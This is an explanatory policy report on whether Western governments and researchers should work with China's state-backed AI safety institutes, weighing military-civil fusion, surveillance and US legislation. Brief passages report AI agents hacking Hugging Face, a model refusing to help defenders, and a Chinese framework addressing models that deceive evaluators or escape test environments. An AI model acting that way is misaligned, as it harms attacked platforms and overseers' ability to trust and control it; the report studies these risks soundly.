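# Chinese State-Backed AI Institutes with National-Security Ties as International Safety Partners

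## The institutes and the forms of contact in dispute

In February 2025, eight Chinese universities, research institutes and think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network meant to represent China in dealings with other countries' AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that study or test advanced AI for serious risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two such institutes in November 2023, and the American one is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 25 March 2025, the US Commerce Department added one of CnAISDA's eight founders, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), to its Entity List. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) that it listed BAAI for developing AI models and chips for defense purposes. Foreign officials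 who accept CnAISDA as a partner in AI safety would therefore be working with a network that includes an institute the US government regards as a contributor to China's military modernization.

The question concerns many institutes besides BAAI. Most of the Chinese bodies that test AI models, publish safety research and appear at international meetings are state-backed, meaning that a ministry, a city or provincial government or the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded, funds or supervises them. Critics accuse some of them of working for the security services or for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The military accusations stem from military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of drawing civilian research and industry into military modernization. Western governments, AI companies and researchers disagree about whether to talk, do research or compare test results with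 such institutes.

Two US lists recur in the argument. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes the Entity List, which names foreign bodies to which exports of US-controlled items need a license. The Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (the SDN list) is far stricter, since US persons may not deal with anyone on it or provide services to them. BAAI is on the Entity List.

### How CnAISDA is built

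CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. In *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, one of the organizers, called it China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, "representing the Chinese side" in dialogue and collaboration with its counterparts. Its members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, BAAI, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, CAICT and CCID. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes it as effectively a consortium, with no clear sign that it is a government office, though all its members are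 subject to state supervision.

Unlike the British and American institutes, CnAISDA does not itself test AI models, though several of its members do so under their own names. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, the fullest study of the network, found that its main job was to represent China abroad and, to a lesser degree, to advise the government at home. The British institute started with a budget of £50 million a year and grew to more than a hundred full-time staff. CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its listed address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. A later article by the same three researchers, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, reported no change in staff or funding after the network's first summer.

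CnAISDA is a network of existing organizations, a form that Canada, France and India had already used. During the second half of 2024, several Chinese groups seemed to be bidding for the role. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that purported to belong to a Chinese AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues point out that a coalition spared the government from choosing a winner. The network structure also makes it hard for a foreign body to deal with CnAISDA as a whole while avoiding BAAI. The network's description of itself from July 2026, sixteen months after the listing, still includes BAAI among the eight founders.

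In the Chinese name, "development" comes before "safety", and the last word means "network" rather than "association". The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and DigiChina notes that Chinese policy thinking about AI security partly predates the international discussion of AI safety and differs from it. A Chinese "safety" test may therefore cover chemical weapons, data leaks, politically unwelcome text, or all three.

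### Who the institutes are

BAAI was launched in November 2018. The Beijing Municipal Government credits the launch to its own science and technology commission and to Haidian District. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) also names the national Ministry of Science and Technology and describes a coalition of academic and business leaders. After the US added it to the Entity List, BAAI protested that it was a "private non-profit scientific research institution" (ABC News, *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*). That describes its legal form, but a city government can still found a private non-profit. BAAI develops large models and gives them away. By its own count, it had released about 200 models, with more than 600 million downloads, as Cheng (2025) reported in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* for the state newspaper China Daily.

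BAAI's technical safety work is mainly a testing platform named FlagEval. Elmgren and Guest (2024) thought its role in bringing people together to discuss safety was more significant, in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, their survey of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes. BAAI's annual conference has included a dedicated AI safety forum, with foreign speakers such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell. BAAI is also closely involved in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint warnings about extreme risks.

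The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (Shanghai AI Laboratory) is also government-backed and produces more technical safety research. A *Profile* by MERICS, a European think tank on China, places it among the state-backed laboratories that lead advanced AI development in China, a role that large companies fill in the United States. Zhou Bowen, who earlier worked at IBM and the online retailer JD.com, has been its director since July 2024. The laboratory's SALAD-Bench is a set of questions that test, among other things, whether a model will help a user with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models, together with test results for Chinese and foreign systems.

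The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that has evaluated AI products for outside parties since 2018. Its Fangsheng testing platform reflects the breadth of *anquan*, with tests for gender bias, violent content, "public order and morality", and "appeals for rights" by the model. Elmgren and Guest read the last category as a possible sign of concern about losing control of AI. CAICT also runs an industry alliance through which seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024. Companies can register for CAICT's tests, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the first round of 2026 has opened.

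CCID, the China Center for Information Industry Development, reports to the same ministry but, unlike the other institutes, has little to do with AI. It coordinates more than twenty organizations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and one of its arms provides the military industry with testing and what it describes as the conversion of military-civilian innovations into products. Singer and colleagues called CCID the most surprising member of CnAISDA. They could only guess at its role, which might be to provide administrative support or to argue for industrial development against the safety researchers.

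The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation raises a different worry because some of its units and commercial affiliates work with public security organs on mass surveillance while also advancing medicine, according to *Eyes Wide Open*, a Hoover Institution case study (Stoff and Tiffert 2021). The study also describes the institute as a world leader in AI research. One of its professors, Zeng Yi, is among the best-known Chinese voices on AI risk. He has briefed the UN Security Council and signed the 2023 statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which opened in September 2024, works as a kind of safety institute for the city and appears to test Chinese models. Despite the name and the shared professor, Beijing-AISI is not a member of CnAISDA.

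Tsinghua University houses three of the institutes. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, leads the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, which works on safety tests. Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet, the State Council, heads the Institute for AI International Governance, which studies policy. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads the Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks. She became CnAISDA's main public advocate, although its website did not name her at the launch.

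Two large laboratories outside the network come up in the same arguments. Zhejiang Lab, in Hangzhou, was created by the Zhejiang provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba. It is discussed mostly because it does so much research with Western universities. Peng Cheng Laboratory, in Shenzhen, supplies computing power and has helped train advanced Chinese models. Its researchers have done some safety work, for example on watermarks that mark a model's origin, and its director, Gao Wen, has written about severe AI accidents. Elmgren and Guest nonetheless judged it less suitable as an international partner because of its close links to the Chinese military.

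The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI) and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory are different organizations with similar names, and evidence about SAIRI's director or research proves nothing about the Laboratory. SAIRI does not belong to CnAISDA. South-South Galaxy's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* lists SAIRI's founders as Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the city's Minhang District, the state developer Lingang Group and the AI company SenseTime. UNIDO's *Yijing Wang*, a speaker's profile, instead credits the Shanghai city government and the university with founding it in 2019. According to the Human Rights Foundation, Lu Jun, a senior scientist at the defense conglomerate China Electronics Technology Group, has been SAIRI's director since 2020.

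### Three forms of contact

People who argue about "cooperation" with these institutes often have different activities in mind. The risk depends mostly on what passes from one side to the other.

In a safety dialogue, the parties exchange views and sometimes agree on a statement. Governments hold official dialogues, while experts and former officials take part in unofficial, or "Track 2", dialogues. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) describes a recent example, which CnAISDA held in Shanghai on 18 July 2026. More than seventy people attended, including visitors from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands and Singapore and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao spoke about misuse, loss of control over AI systems that work for long periods, and the erosion of people's own thinking.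 Participants then discussed test methods, mutual recognition of standards and the role of AI safety institutes. Nobody needs to hand over software or data at such a meeting, although a specialist can reveal a good deal in conversation.

Joint research passes on more, because the partners share data, code and unfinished ideas over months, students and staff may move between laboratories, and each side picks up skills that never appear in the published paper. Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) reports that SAIRI and Zhejiang Lab have produced roughly 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020. That figure comes from the research firm Strategy Risks, which the foundation sponsored, and it covers AI research in general. The subjects that the foundation highlights are multi-object tracking, infrared detection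 and gait recognition, none of which is AI safety. The count is therefore better evidence of how open Western universities have been than of what joint work on safety would transfer. Policy papers, such as the one on extreme AI risks that Yao and Xue wrote with Western colleagues for the journal *Science*, transfer hardly any engineering knowledge.

Evaluation exchange is the sharing of tests, test results, methods or model access between bodies that measure what AI systems can do. Some of it carries almost no risk. When Shanghai AI Laboratory ran its 2025 tests with Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software, it used a tool that anyone can download, and the two sides did not have to meet. Singapore's work with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, involved closer contact. Exchanges are more sensitive when they involve detailed tests of whether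 a model can help make a pathogen or break into a network. Such tests are dual-use, meaning useful for both civilian and military ends, because the questions, the methods for drawing out the ability and the list of successes would all help someone seeking the ability itself. Access to a model before its release exposes even more.

### Two senses of "credible partner"

Advocates and opponents of contact both ask whether the Chinese institutes are credible, but they often mean different things. One meaning is that an institute can be trusted to keep what it receives away from weapons programs and the police. The other is that its people can say frankly what they know about Chinese models and can get Chinese companies or ministries to act on what they agree to abroad.

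Gao Wen of Peng Cheng Laboratory has spoken openly about the dangers of AI, but his laboratory's military links make it a poor place to send anything sensitive. CnAISDA's central office presents nearly the opposite problem. It has no research teams of its own, so it has little use for dangerous test results, but it also has nobody to carry out a technical promise. In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues left open whether its standing abroad would change any policy in China. Evidence of defense work therefore doesn't show that an institute's scientists are insincere about AI risk, but even when they are clearly sincere, that doesn't guarantee where the institute's research ends up.

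How much each sense matters depends on the form of contact. In a dialogue, candor and influence matter most, because the participants need to share little of military value. In joint technical research, the main concern is misuse, and a partner with no influence in Beijing can still be a good co-author. In an evaluation exchange, candor and misuse both matter, because the foreign side has to be able to believe the results it receives and accept how the recipient uses the results it provides.

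## The case for working with the institutes

The argument for contact with the institutes has four steps. First, some of the worst risks from advanced AI cross borders, whoever causes them. Second, the institutes test Chinese models and advise China's leaders, and no Chinese body without state ties has comparable influence. Third, contact with the institutes changes what Chinese developers and officials do, or at least produces information. Fourth, Western participants can keep leaks of knowledge small. Few advocates set out all four steps, and advocates differ in what they want from the contact.

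### What the advocates ask for

Scott Singer, lead author of the 2025 study of CnAISDA, made the narrowest request. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he asked the two governments to discuss how to test models for extreme risks. He rejected "chips for safety", a trade in which the United States would ease its export controls on AI chips in return for Chinese safety commitments. In the 2025 study, Singer and colleagues had given broader advice, suggesting that foreigners spend less effort on formal international structures and more on helping Chinese bodies take up shared technical concerns for their own reasons.

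China analysts at the Asia Society, an American policy organization, want US officials to deal with the institutes directly. Their paper, *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, urges Washington to "map and engage this network deliberately" and not to treat ministries as the only bodies worth talking to. It says that US officials, including CAISI's, have not yet engaged seriously with China's AI safety community.

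At the fifth meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, in London in 2026, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others called on governments to recognize a common threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, and to commit to coordinated prevention, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They did not ask anyone to work with particular institutes, but Yao is a dean at Tsinghua, so the meetings involve contact with a state-backed university.

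Fu Ying, CnAISDA's main public advocate, asks for a change in the political climate. *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), written just after the network's launch, described two levels of Chinese concern about AI safety, present applications and future risks, and added geopolitical interference as a third. Fu blamed American efforts to block China's technological progress for "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation". In September 2026, Xiao Qian, her deputy at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, argued for practical cooperation alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). In the Chinese version on the center's website, she asked more specifically for no new round of sanctions or technology restrictions before talks.

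Singer wants contact while the export controls stay in place, whereas Fu and Xiao see such restrictions as part of the problem. So a Western official could accept all of Singer's case and still refuse what Fu wants.

### Risks that cross borders

Singer argued that a model can cause catastrophic harm "whether a model is built in San Francisco or Shenzhen". He noted that two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, had already found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and he expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon. Two American advocates of talks on loss of control made the same case in Shanghai and Beijing. Kelly and Beall write in *Ahead of Beijing* that neither country can manage these risks alone, and that common cause on them "is not a concession".

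For misuse, the evidence for this step is solid. Chinese developers give away many of their strongest models, so any weakness in a model's safeguards is present in every copy. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites a risk evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did.

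American models can cause trouble too. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The defenders used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, after an American model refused to help. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), a set of observations on that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai, the researcher Kristy Loke cites this as evidence that the two countries' AI development isn't zero-sum. It also shows that a Chinese model can help American defenders without any agreement between institutes, because its developer published it.

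Other parts of the claim depend more on forecasts. The London signatories expected people with minimal technical skill to gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year, and they described loss of control over AI systems as a more distant challenge. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao adds the danger that one government may mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. That is a good reason to have a channel between governments, but a weaker reason to work with a research institute, which could not speak for Beijing in a crisis.

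These arguments, if correct, are a reason to talk to someone in China. The case for talking to the state-backed institutes in particular depends on what they can do there.

### What influence the institutes have

There is good evidence that the institutes can test advanced models. Paul Triolo, who attended the Shanghai conference for the Asia Society, thought Shanghai AI Laboratory was perhaps the most capable evaluator in China. The laboratory trains large models itself, which he argued gives its staff knowledge that outside testers can't easily acquire, such as how safety training affects a model's other abilities. Its testing platform, OpenCompass, covers hundreds of benchmarks and includes closed models.

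The institutes' influence on China's leaders is harder to establish. Singer and colleagues describe Chinese academics as one of the main routes by which policy ideas reach officials. According to the Asia Society analysts, China's foreign ministry lacks the technical capacity to assess advanced models and depends heavily on outside experts, including Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership body, held a study session on AI. The official account warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues thought CnAISDA's members might be influencing the leadership's thinking, but they inferred this from the members' good connections and the concerns they share with the leadership. Other advisers could have prompted the same language.

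The Asia Society analysts describe an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, meaning that the people who know how to test models have no power to give orders, and the agencies with that power lack the expertise. CnAISDA's leading figures have access to officials but no formal negotiating authority. The analysts still consider them the most likely source of the technical expertise and working-level trust that an official channel would need. Concordia AI is the most obvious alternative outside the state institutes, but even its risk framework was joint work with Shanghai AI Laboratory.

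Chinese companies are a more serious alternative. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu build the models that most concern foreign governments, and they decide how to train them and when to release them. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that China's binding rules place duties on companies that offer AI services to the public. Regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but an independent evaluator has no enforceable right to continuing access while a company trains a model. Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory could demand other developers' models before release, or that its findings automatically affected regulatory approval. Singer wants US companies to help prepare for talks because they know their products best, and the same reasoning presumably applies to Chinese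 companies.

Alvin Graylin, also of the Asia Society, reported from Shanghai that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with government rules, not as a research priority of their own. If so, the people who advise on the rules and design the tests may influence these companies more than a foreign visitor would. For example, companies signed safety commitments through CAICT's industry alliance. Going straight to the companies would not always avoid the state, either, since Graylin describes DeepSeek as now partly state-owned.

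This reply is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. DeepSeek was absent when the commitments came up again in Shanghai in 2025, and AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese companies that had signed a similar international pledge from the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled it. Graylin also found that regulators still focused on controlling information and paid little attention to catastrophic misuse. The newest version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee publishes, does mention models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, but Zhao notes that the framework is guidance. The institutes' influence over companies therefore depends on whether ministries turn such guidance into rules. The evidence supports treating the institutes as useful partners in addition to companies and regulators, but not as substitutes for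 either.

### Whether contact changes practice

Singer and colleagues' main evidence that contact matters is the history of CnAISDA. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, the American physicist and AI researcher Max Tegmark spoke on a panel about AI safety, and several Chinese panelists responded with enthusiasm for a Chinese AI safety institute. CnAISDA launched eight months later. The commitments that Chinese companies signed in December 2024 also closely resembled those that developers from several countries made in Seoul that May. Singer and colleagues conclude that ideas about safety can spread between political systems without a treaty when they suit each country's interests.

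The order of events fits that explanation but doesn't rule out others. Singer and colleagues themselves think the government backed CnAISDA mostly because it wanted a part in global discussions. An institute created for that purpose could attend many meetings without making any model safer.

Advocates of unofficial talks make a more modest claim. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has held talks on AI and national security with Tsinghua since 2019. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the talks' survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust" and says participants can test ideas before their governments have settled positions. MacCarthy and Schonander credit these talks with helping to prepare the official US-China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Singer, however, judged that the meeting made no meaningful progress, because the Americans brought technical experts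 to discuss extreme risks and the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted to discuss export controls.

People who have negotiated with China tend to expect less. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel supports new talks but warns from his experience as a US diplomat that past efforts have turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or collapsed over unrelated disputes. He cites Concordia AI's count of twelve unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West and says they have brought important safety risks to light. That is useful, but it is much less than changing how a company tests its models.

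### Contact as a source of insight

Another argument for contact is that it helps Americans understand Chinese AI, which would be useful even if no Chinese developer ever changed its behavior. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, July 2026) reported that former senior US officials responsible for China affairs thought new talks on AI risks would serve American national security, even if they were only talk. At an Asia Society event in San Francisco, Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation from a national security standpoint". She said talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI and learn what has succeeded and failed. Americans who stay away, she argued, lose the chance to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit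 it".

Advocates often combine this argument with the one about reducing shared risk, but the two have different requirements. Reducing risk requires a partner who takes the danger seriously and can act on it. An American who visits a Chinese laboratory to learn how its models fail doesn't have to believe that the hosts are sincere, or even that they avoid military work, and the visit may be more informative if the laboratory has defense ties.

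Chu was talking about dialogue with Chinese officials, but her reasoning also applies fairly well to the institutes, whose researchers probably know more than diplomats about how Chinese models perform. Singer and colleagues also list insight into China's approach as a benefit of CnAISDA, separate from the opportunity to work on safety.

Graylin's conversations in Shanghai show both the value and the limits of such contact. Practitioners told him that Huawei's AI chips were roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones, which is useful to anyone judging whether export controls work. Laboratory leaders told him they felt no government pressure to stop releasing their models openly. But that same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Graylin could not tell whether the laboratories were uninformed, the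 government was divided over the policy, or the planned restriction was narrower than it sounded. Visitors can learn from their hosts without trusting them, but they need some independent way to check what they are told.

Foreigners can already learn a good deal by reading Chinese papers and testing the models that Chinese developers release. Contact adds the chance to learn about unpublished work, such as failed experiments and unreleased systems, but Chinese participants have the most reason to be guarded about those subjects. Chu's remark about exploiting vulnerabilities would give them another reason to be guarded. Reducing shared risk requires frank discussion of failures, which will be harder for a delegation that comes looking for weaknesses. Its hosts will also be learning about American systems.

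### Keeping the cost low

To guard against leaks, Singer proposes setting limits in advance. The two sides could discuss how to organize red teams, but they should not explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data or share specialist knowledge from dual-use fields such as biology. He also wants the US government to consult AI companies beforehand so that nobody accidentally reveals trade secrets or national security information, while keeping in mind that the companies have their own interests.

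These precautions are sensible, but whether they would be enough is mostly a matter of judgment. Singer recommends the limits without showing that participants would keep to them, and opinions differ on which subjects are safe. The US government is cautious in its own work. A June 2026 executive order set up a process for testing the cyber abilities of advanced models, and the Asia Society analysts note that even the benchmark is classified, because the thresholds could reveal something about American cyber operations. Chinese researchers have argued that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system itself, which officials in Washington can easily interpret as a request for sensitive technology. The claim that leaks will do little harm is therefore easiest to believe when cooperation is limited to conversation.

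Graylin argues that an arrangement with China is worthwhile if it improves on the present situation and creates a new "verification surface", something each side can observe about the other without trusting it. His examples of such arrangements are a shared vocabulary for AI incidents, a set of tests that both countries recognize, and a conditional trial in which Washington removes a few non-sensitive companies from its restricted lists. He concedes that sceptics have a point about motive, since China's offers require Beijing to give up little and could require Washington to give up a good deal. His precedent is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed while expecting to remain adversaries.

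The vocabulary and the tests fit that standard better than the removals do. Taking a company off a list gives it access to goods and technology, and Washington could relist it later but could not recover what it had already acquired. Graylin was more worried about the United States, which he thought had neither the officials in place to carry out such a technical arrangement nor a political coalition to sustain it.

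## The case for keeping away from them

Most people who argue for keeping away from China's state-backed institutes work on research security, which means protecting universities and laboratories from unwanted transfers of knowledge. They write about university science in general and rarely mention AI safety, so applying their arguments to safety work takes some extrapolation.

Jeffrey Stoff left the US government in 2021 after 18 years and founded the Center for Research Security & Integrity, an American non-profit. He told the research firm Kharon that "we absolutely need red lines for collaboration." In *Written Testimony of Jeffrey Stoff* (2025), given to a Senate committee, he counted about 27,000 papers since 2019 that US-based researchers had written with Chinese military bodies, defense companies and defense universities. He admits that this is "a crude measure" that doesn't show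 what each project involved. He wants American institutions to report their agreements with Chinese partners to the State Department, and he wants the department to refuse student and postdoctoral visas to anyone affiliated with an organization on a US restricted list, including the Entity List.

The Human Rights Foundation and its research partner Strategy Risks ask for less than Stoff does, calling for mandatory human rights checks on partners, full disclosure of international partnerships, and broader ethics mandates for AI institutes. Some members of Congress go further than Stoff, with bills that would cut off research money or ban joint AI work.

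### What the state can ask of an institute

Those who argue for keeping away start from military-civil fusion, which they believe obliges a state-backed institute to serve the armed forces when asked, whatever its researchers want. Stoff told Kharon that even if a Chinese researcher has no interest in military applications, the university does, and "any work they do abroad must ultimately serve the state's strategic goals". Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, made a broader claim while promoting a bill on trade secrets, saying that "in China, everything is an instrument controlled by the state" (The Ripon Advance, *Moolenaar's bill would toughen penalties for trade secret theft*, 2026).

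Kharon's main example is a light-alloys laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, one of SAIRI's founders. Between 2011 and 2014 the laboratory developed parts for a PLA hypersonic vehicle. Military officials stationed observers there and eventually wanted daily progress reports. Throughout this period the university ran a joint engineering institute with the University of Michigan, and the laboratory worked with Western partners without disclosing its military project.

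The case shows that a laboratory can do weapons work alongside a civilian partnership without the foreign partner knowing. It is weaker evidence of coercion, because the laboratory's director had already become chief scientist of a PLA project on alloys for future weapons. Whether its partner was willing or coerced hardly mattered for Michigan, but the distinction matters more for an institute with no known military work, where the objection depends entirely on a prediction that the PLA will ask for help and the institute will be unable to refuse.

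### What carries over from safety work

Stoff worries more about the "practical expertise" that Chinese researchers gain from foreign colleagues than about what journals publish. In his testimony he describes scientists who worked on advanced hearing aids with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They also held appointments at, or worked with, a Chinese naval research division on underwater warfare and a defense laboratory on radar. Hearing aids, sonar and radar all depend on signal processing, so skill in one helps with the others.

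Some AI safety research also has offensive or military uses. Someone who learns to get around one model's safeguards can try the same methods on another, and training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably would be useful to an army. American officials might still welcome some of these uses, because a Chinese military that can keep its AI systems under control is less likely to cause an accident.

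Cameron Tracy, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who trained in materials science, told Kharon that a strong, light metal can go into weapons, cars or laptops, which makes intent hard to judge from the research alone. AI safety work presents the same difficulty. A project with a harmless title can still have military uses, but that possibility doesn't show that the researchers intend them or that the project would add much to what the PLA already knows.

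### Prestige and promises

Opponents also object to what an institute gains simply by having foreign partners. Stoff lists "laundering the reputations of foreign research institutions" among the harms, and says some Chinese papers name foreign co-authors who had no real part in the research. On this view, an institute on a US list can use joint papers and conferences to regain standing and access that the listing should have taken away. But the Entity List restricts exports, and treating a conference invitation as a way around it assumes the list has a broader purpose. Stoff assumes something like this when he proposes using the list to refuse visas.

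Finally, opponents argue that nobody can check the institutes' safety promises. Stoff's closest evidence comes from medical research. Chinese institutions sent NIH what the agency calls "comfort letters" about scientists under investigation for hiding foreign appointments. In one case, a senior official at a Chinese university wrote that a scientist was only an honorary guest with a "gentlemen's agreement". The scientist's American employer then found documents showing a formal three-year position under a state talent program. Stoff also recalls Chinese partners of US agencies failing to provide promised data or staff, and notes that Chinese data laws can prevent researchers from sharing the data behind a published result.

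None of these cases involved a promise about AI safety. The American employer caught the lie in the comfort letter, and some AI promises can also be checked. For example, anyone can test whether a released model refuses to help make a pathogen. An outsider would find it much harder to tell whether an institute had stopped a dangerous training run or kept a partner's test questions from the PLA. That difficulty is a good reason not to share sensitive tests on the strength of an assurance. It matters less in a safety dialogue, where participants can listen to a claim without relying on it.

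### Complicity in surveillance

A separate moral argument is that Western researchers should not assist institutions that take part in mass surveillance and repression, or lend them respectability. This argument would hold even if no military secret ever leaked. The Human Rights Foundation applies it to SAIRI and Zhejiang Lab, which Strategy Risks describes as part of China's surveillance apparatus. The foundation objects that Western taxpayers pay for research that helps institutions involved in repression. It also faults academics who study AI ethics. Of about thirty major AI ethics centers reviewed, only two had publicly condemned Chinese AI abuses between 2020 and 2025.

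Stoff applies the argument to a founding member of CnAISDA, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. He says the institute's commercial affiliates developed surveillance technology for use in Xinjiang, where the authorities have detained members of Muslim minorities. He found 676 papers from between 2019 and January 2025 that the institute's researchers wrote with US-based co-authors. He argues that foreign researchers in fields such as facial recognition must assume their Chinese partners may be looking for surveillance applications.

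The argument is strongest when the joint work itself helps the police, as research on recognizing people by their gait could. A test of whether a model will explain how to grow a pathogen almost certainly wouldn't help them. But a Western laboratory could help to improve censorship through other safety work, even if it gave the PLA nothing. Chinese safety tests can cover politically unwelcome text, and the methods for detecting dangerous requests can also detect dissent.

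Even when the work is of no use to the police, people can object to the association itself. Rules about data cannot answer this objection, which is to treating the institute as a respectable colleague. But refusing contact can also harm people, including Chinese citizens, if it leaves a shared danger unaddressed. Someone who takes repression seriously could reasonably decide either way on a narrow safety project. The foundation's own demands for checks and disclosure leave room to judge each partnership separately.

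### The bills in Congress

Senator Josh Hawley's bill comes closest to complete refusal. He introduced it on 29 January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a low-cost model that alarmed American investors. According to *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, from his office, the bill would ban trade in AI technology with China, American investment in Chinese AI, and AI research by American companies in China or with Chinese companies. PolicyRisk's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* adds that the bill would bar universities and researchers from knowingly working on AI with Chinese "entities of concern", presumably including on joint safety tests.

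Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, objected that the bill could stifle American innovation and damage the technical lead it was supposed to protect. The bill has a single sponsor (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2025), and at the end of August 2026 it had not advanced beyond introduction and referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

Moolenaar's SAFE Research Act would have barred federal agencies from funding the research of scientists who were affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity", or whose collaborators were, according to the text in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025). The University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill Is Released* (2025) notes that the measure covered the previous five years and counted taking part in conferences as collaboration. If BAAI had qualified as a hostile foreign entity, an American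 computer scientist could have lost federal funding for speaking at its safety forum.

The House passed the measure in September 2025 as part of the annual defense bill. More than 750 scholars signed a letter against it, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025). Two university associations complained that it was "not marked up or carefully debated at all", the American Institute of Physics reported. House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final defense act that December.

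Moolenaar tried again in May 2026, this time with Senator Jim Banks. Their Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act would stop federally funded institutions from doing joint research, writing papers, sharing data or exchanging staff with entities on US restricted lists, according to Asianet Newsable's *US lawmakers introduce bill to block China from federal research*. Agencies could grant waivers for national security, scientific advancement or public health if they notified Congress, and some AI safety projects might qualify. The House version went to the science committee, and the Senate version was still in committee in June, according to WTFVote's *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026). Moolenaar was still asking for a government-wide ban in July, according to *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*.

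The 2026 defense act did keep a narrower restriction. Section 215 continues a limit on Pentagon research funding for people who receive support from institutions on the Pentagon's own list of risky foreign partners, according to the Association of American Universities' *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*. The 2027 act is unfinished. The House passed its version in July 2026, but a Senate vote to begin debate had failed a week earlier, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with a Senate committee's draft.

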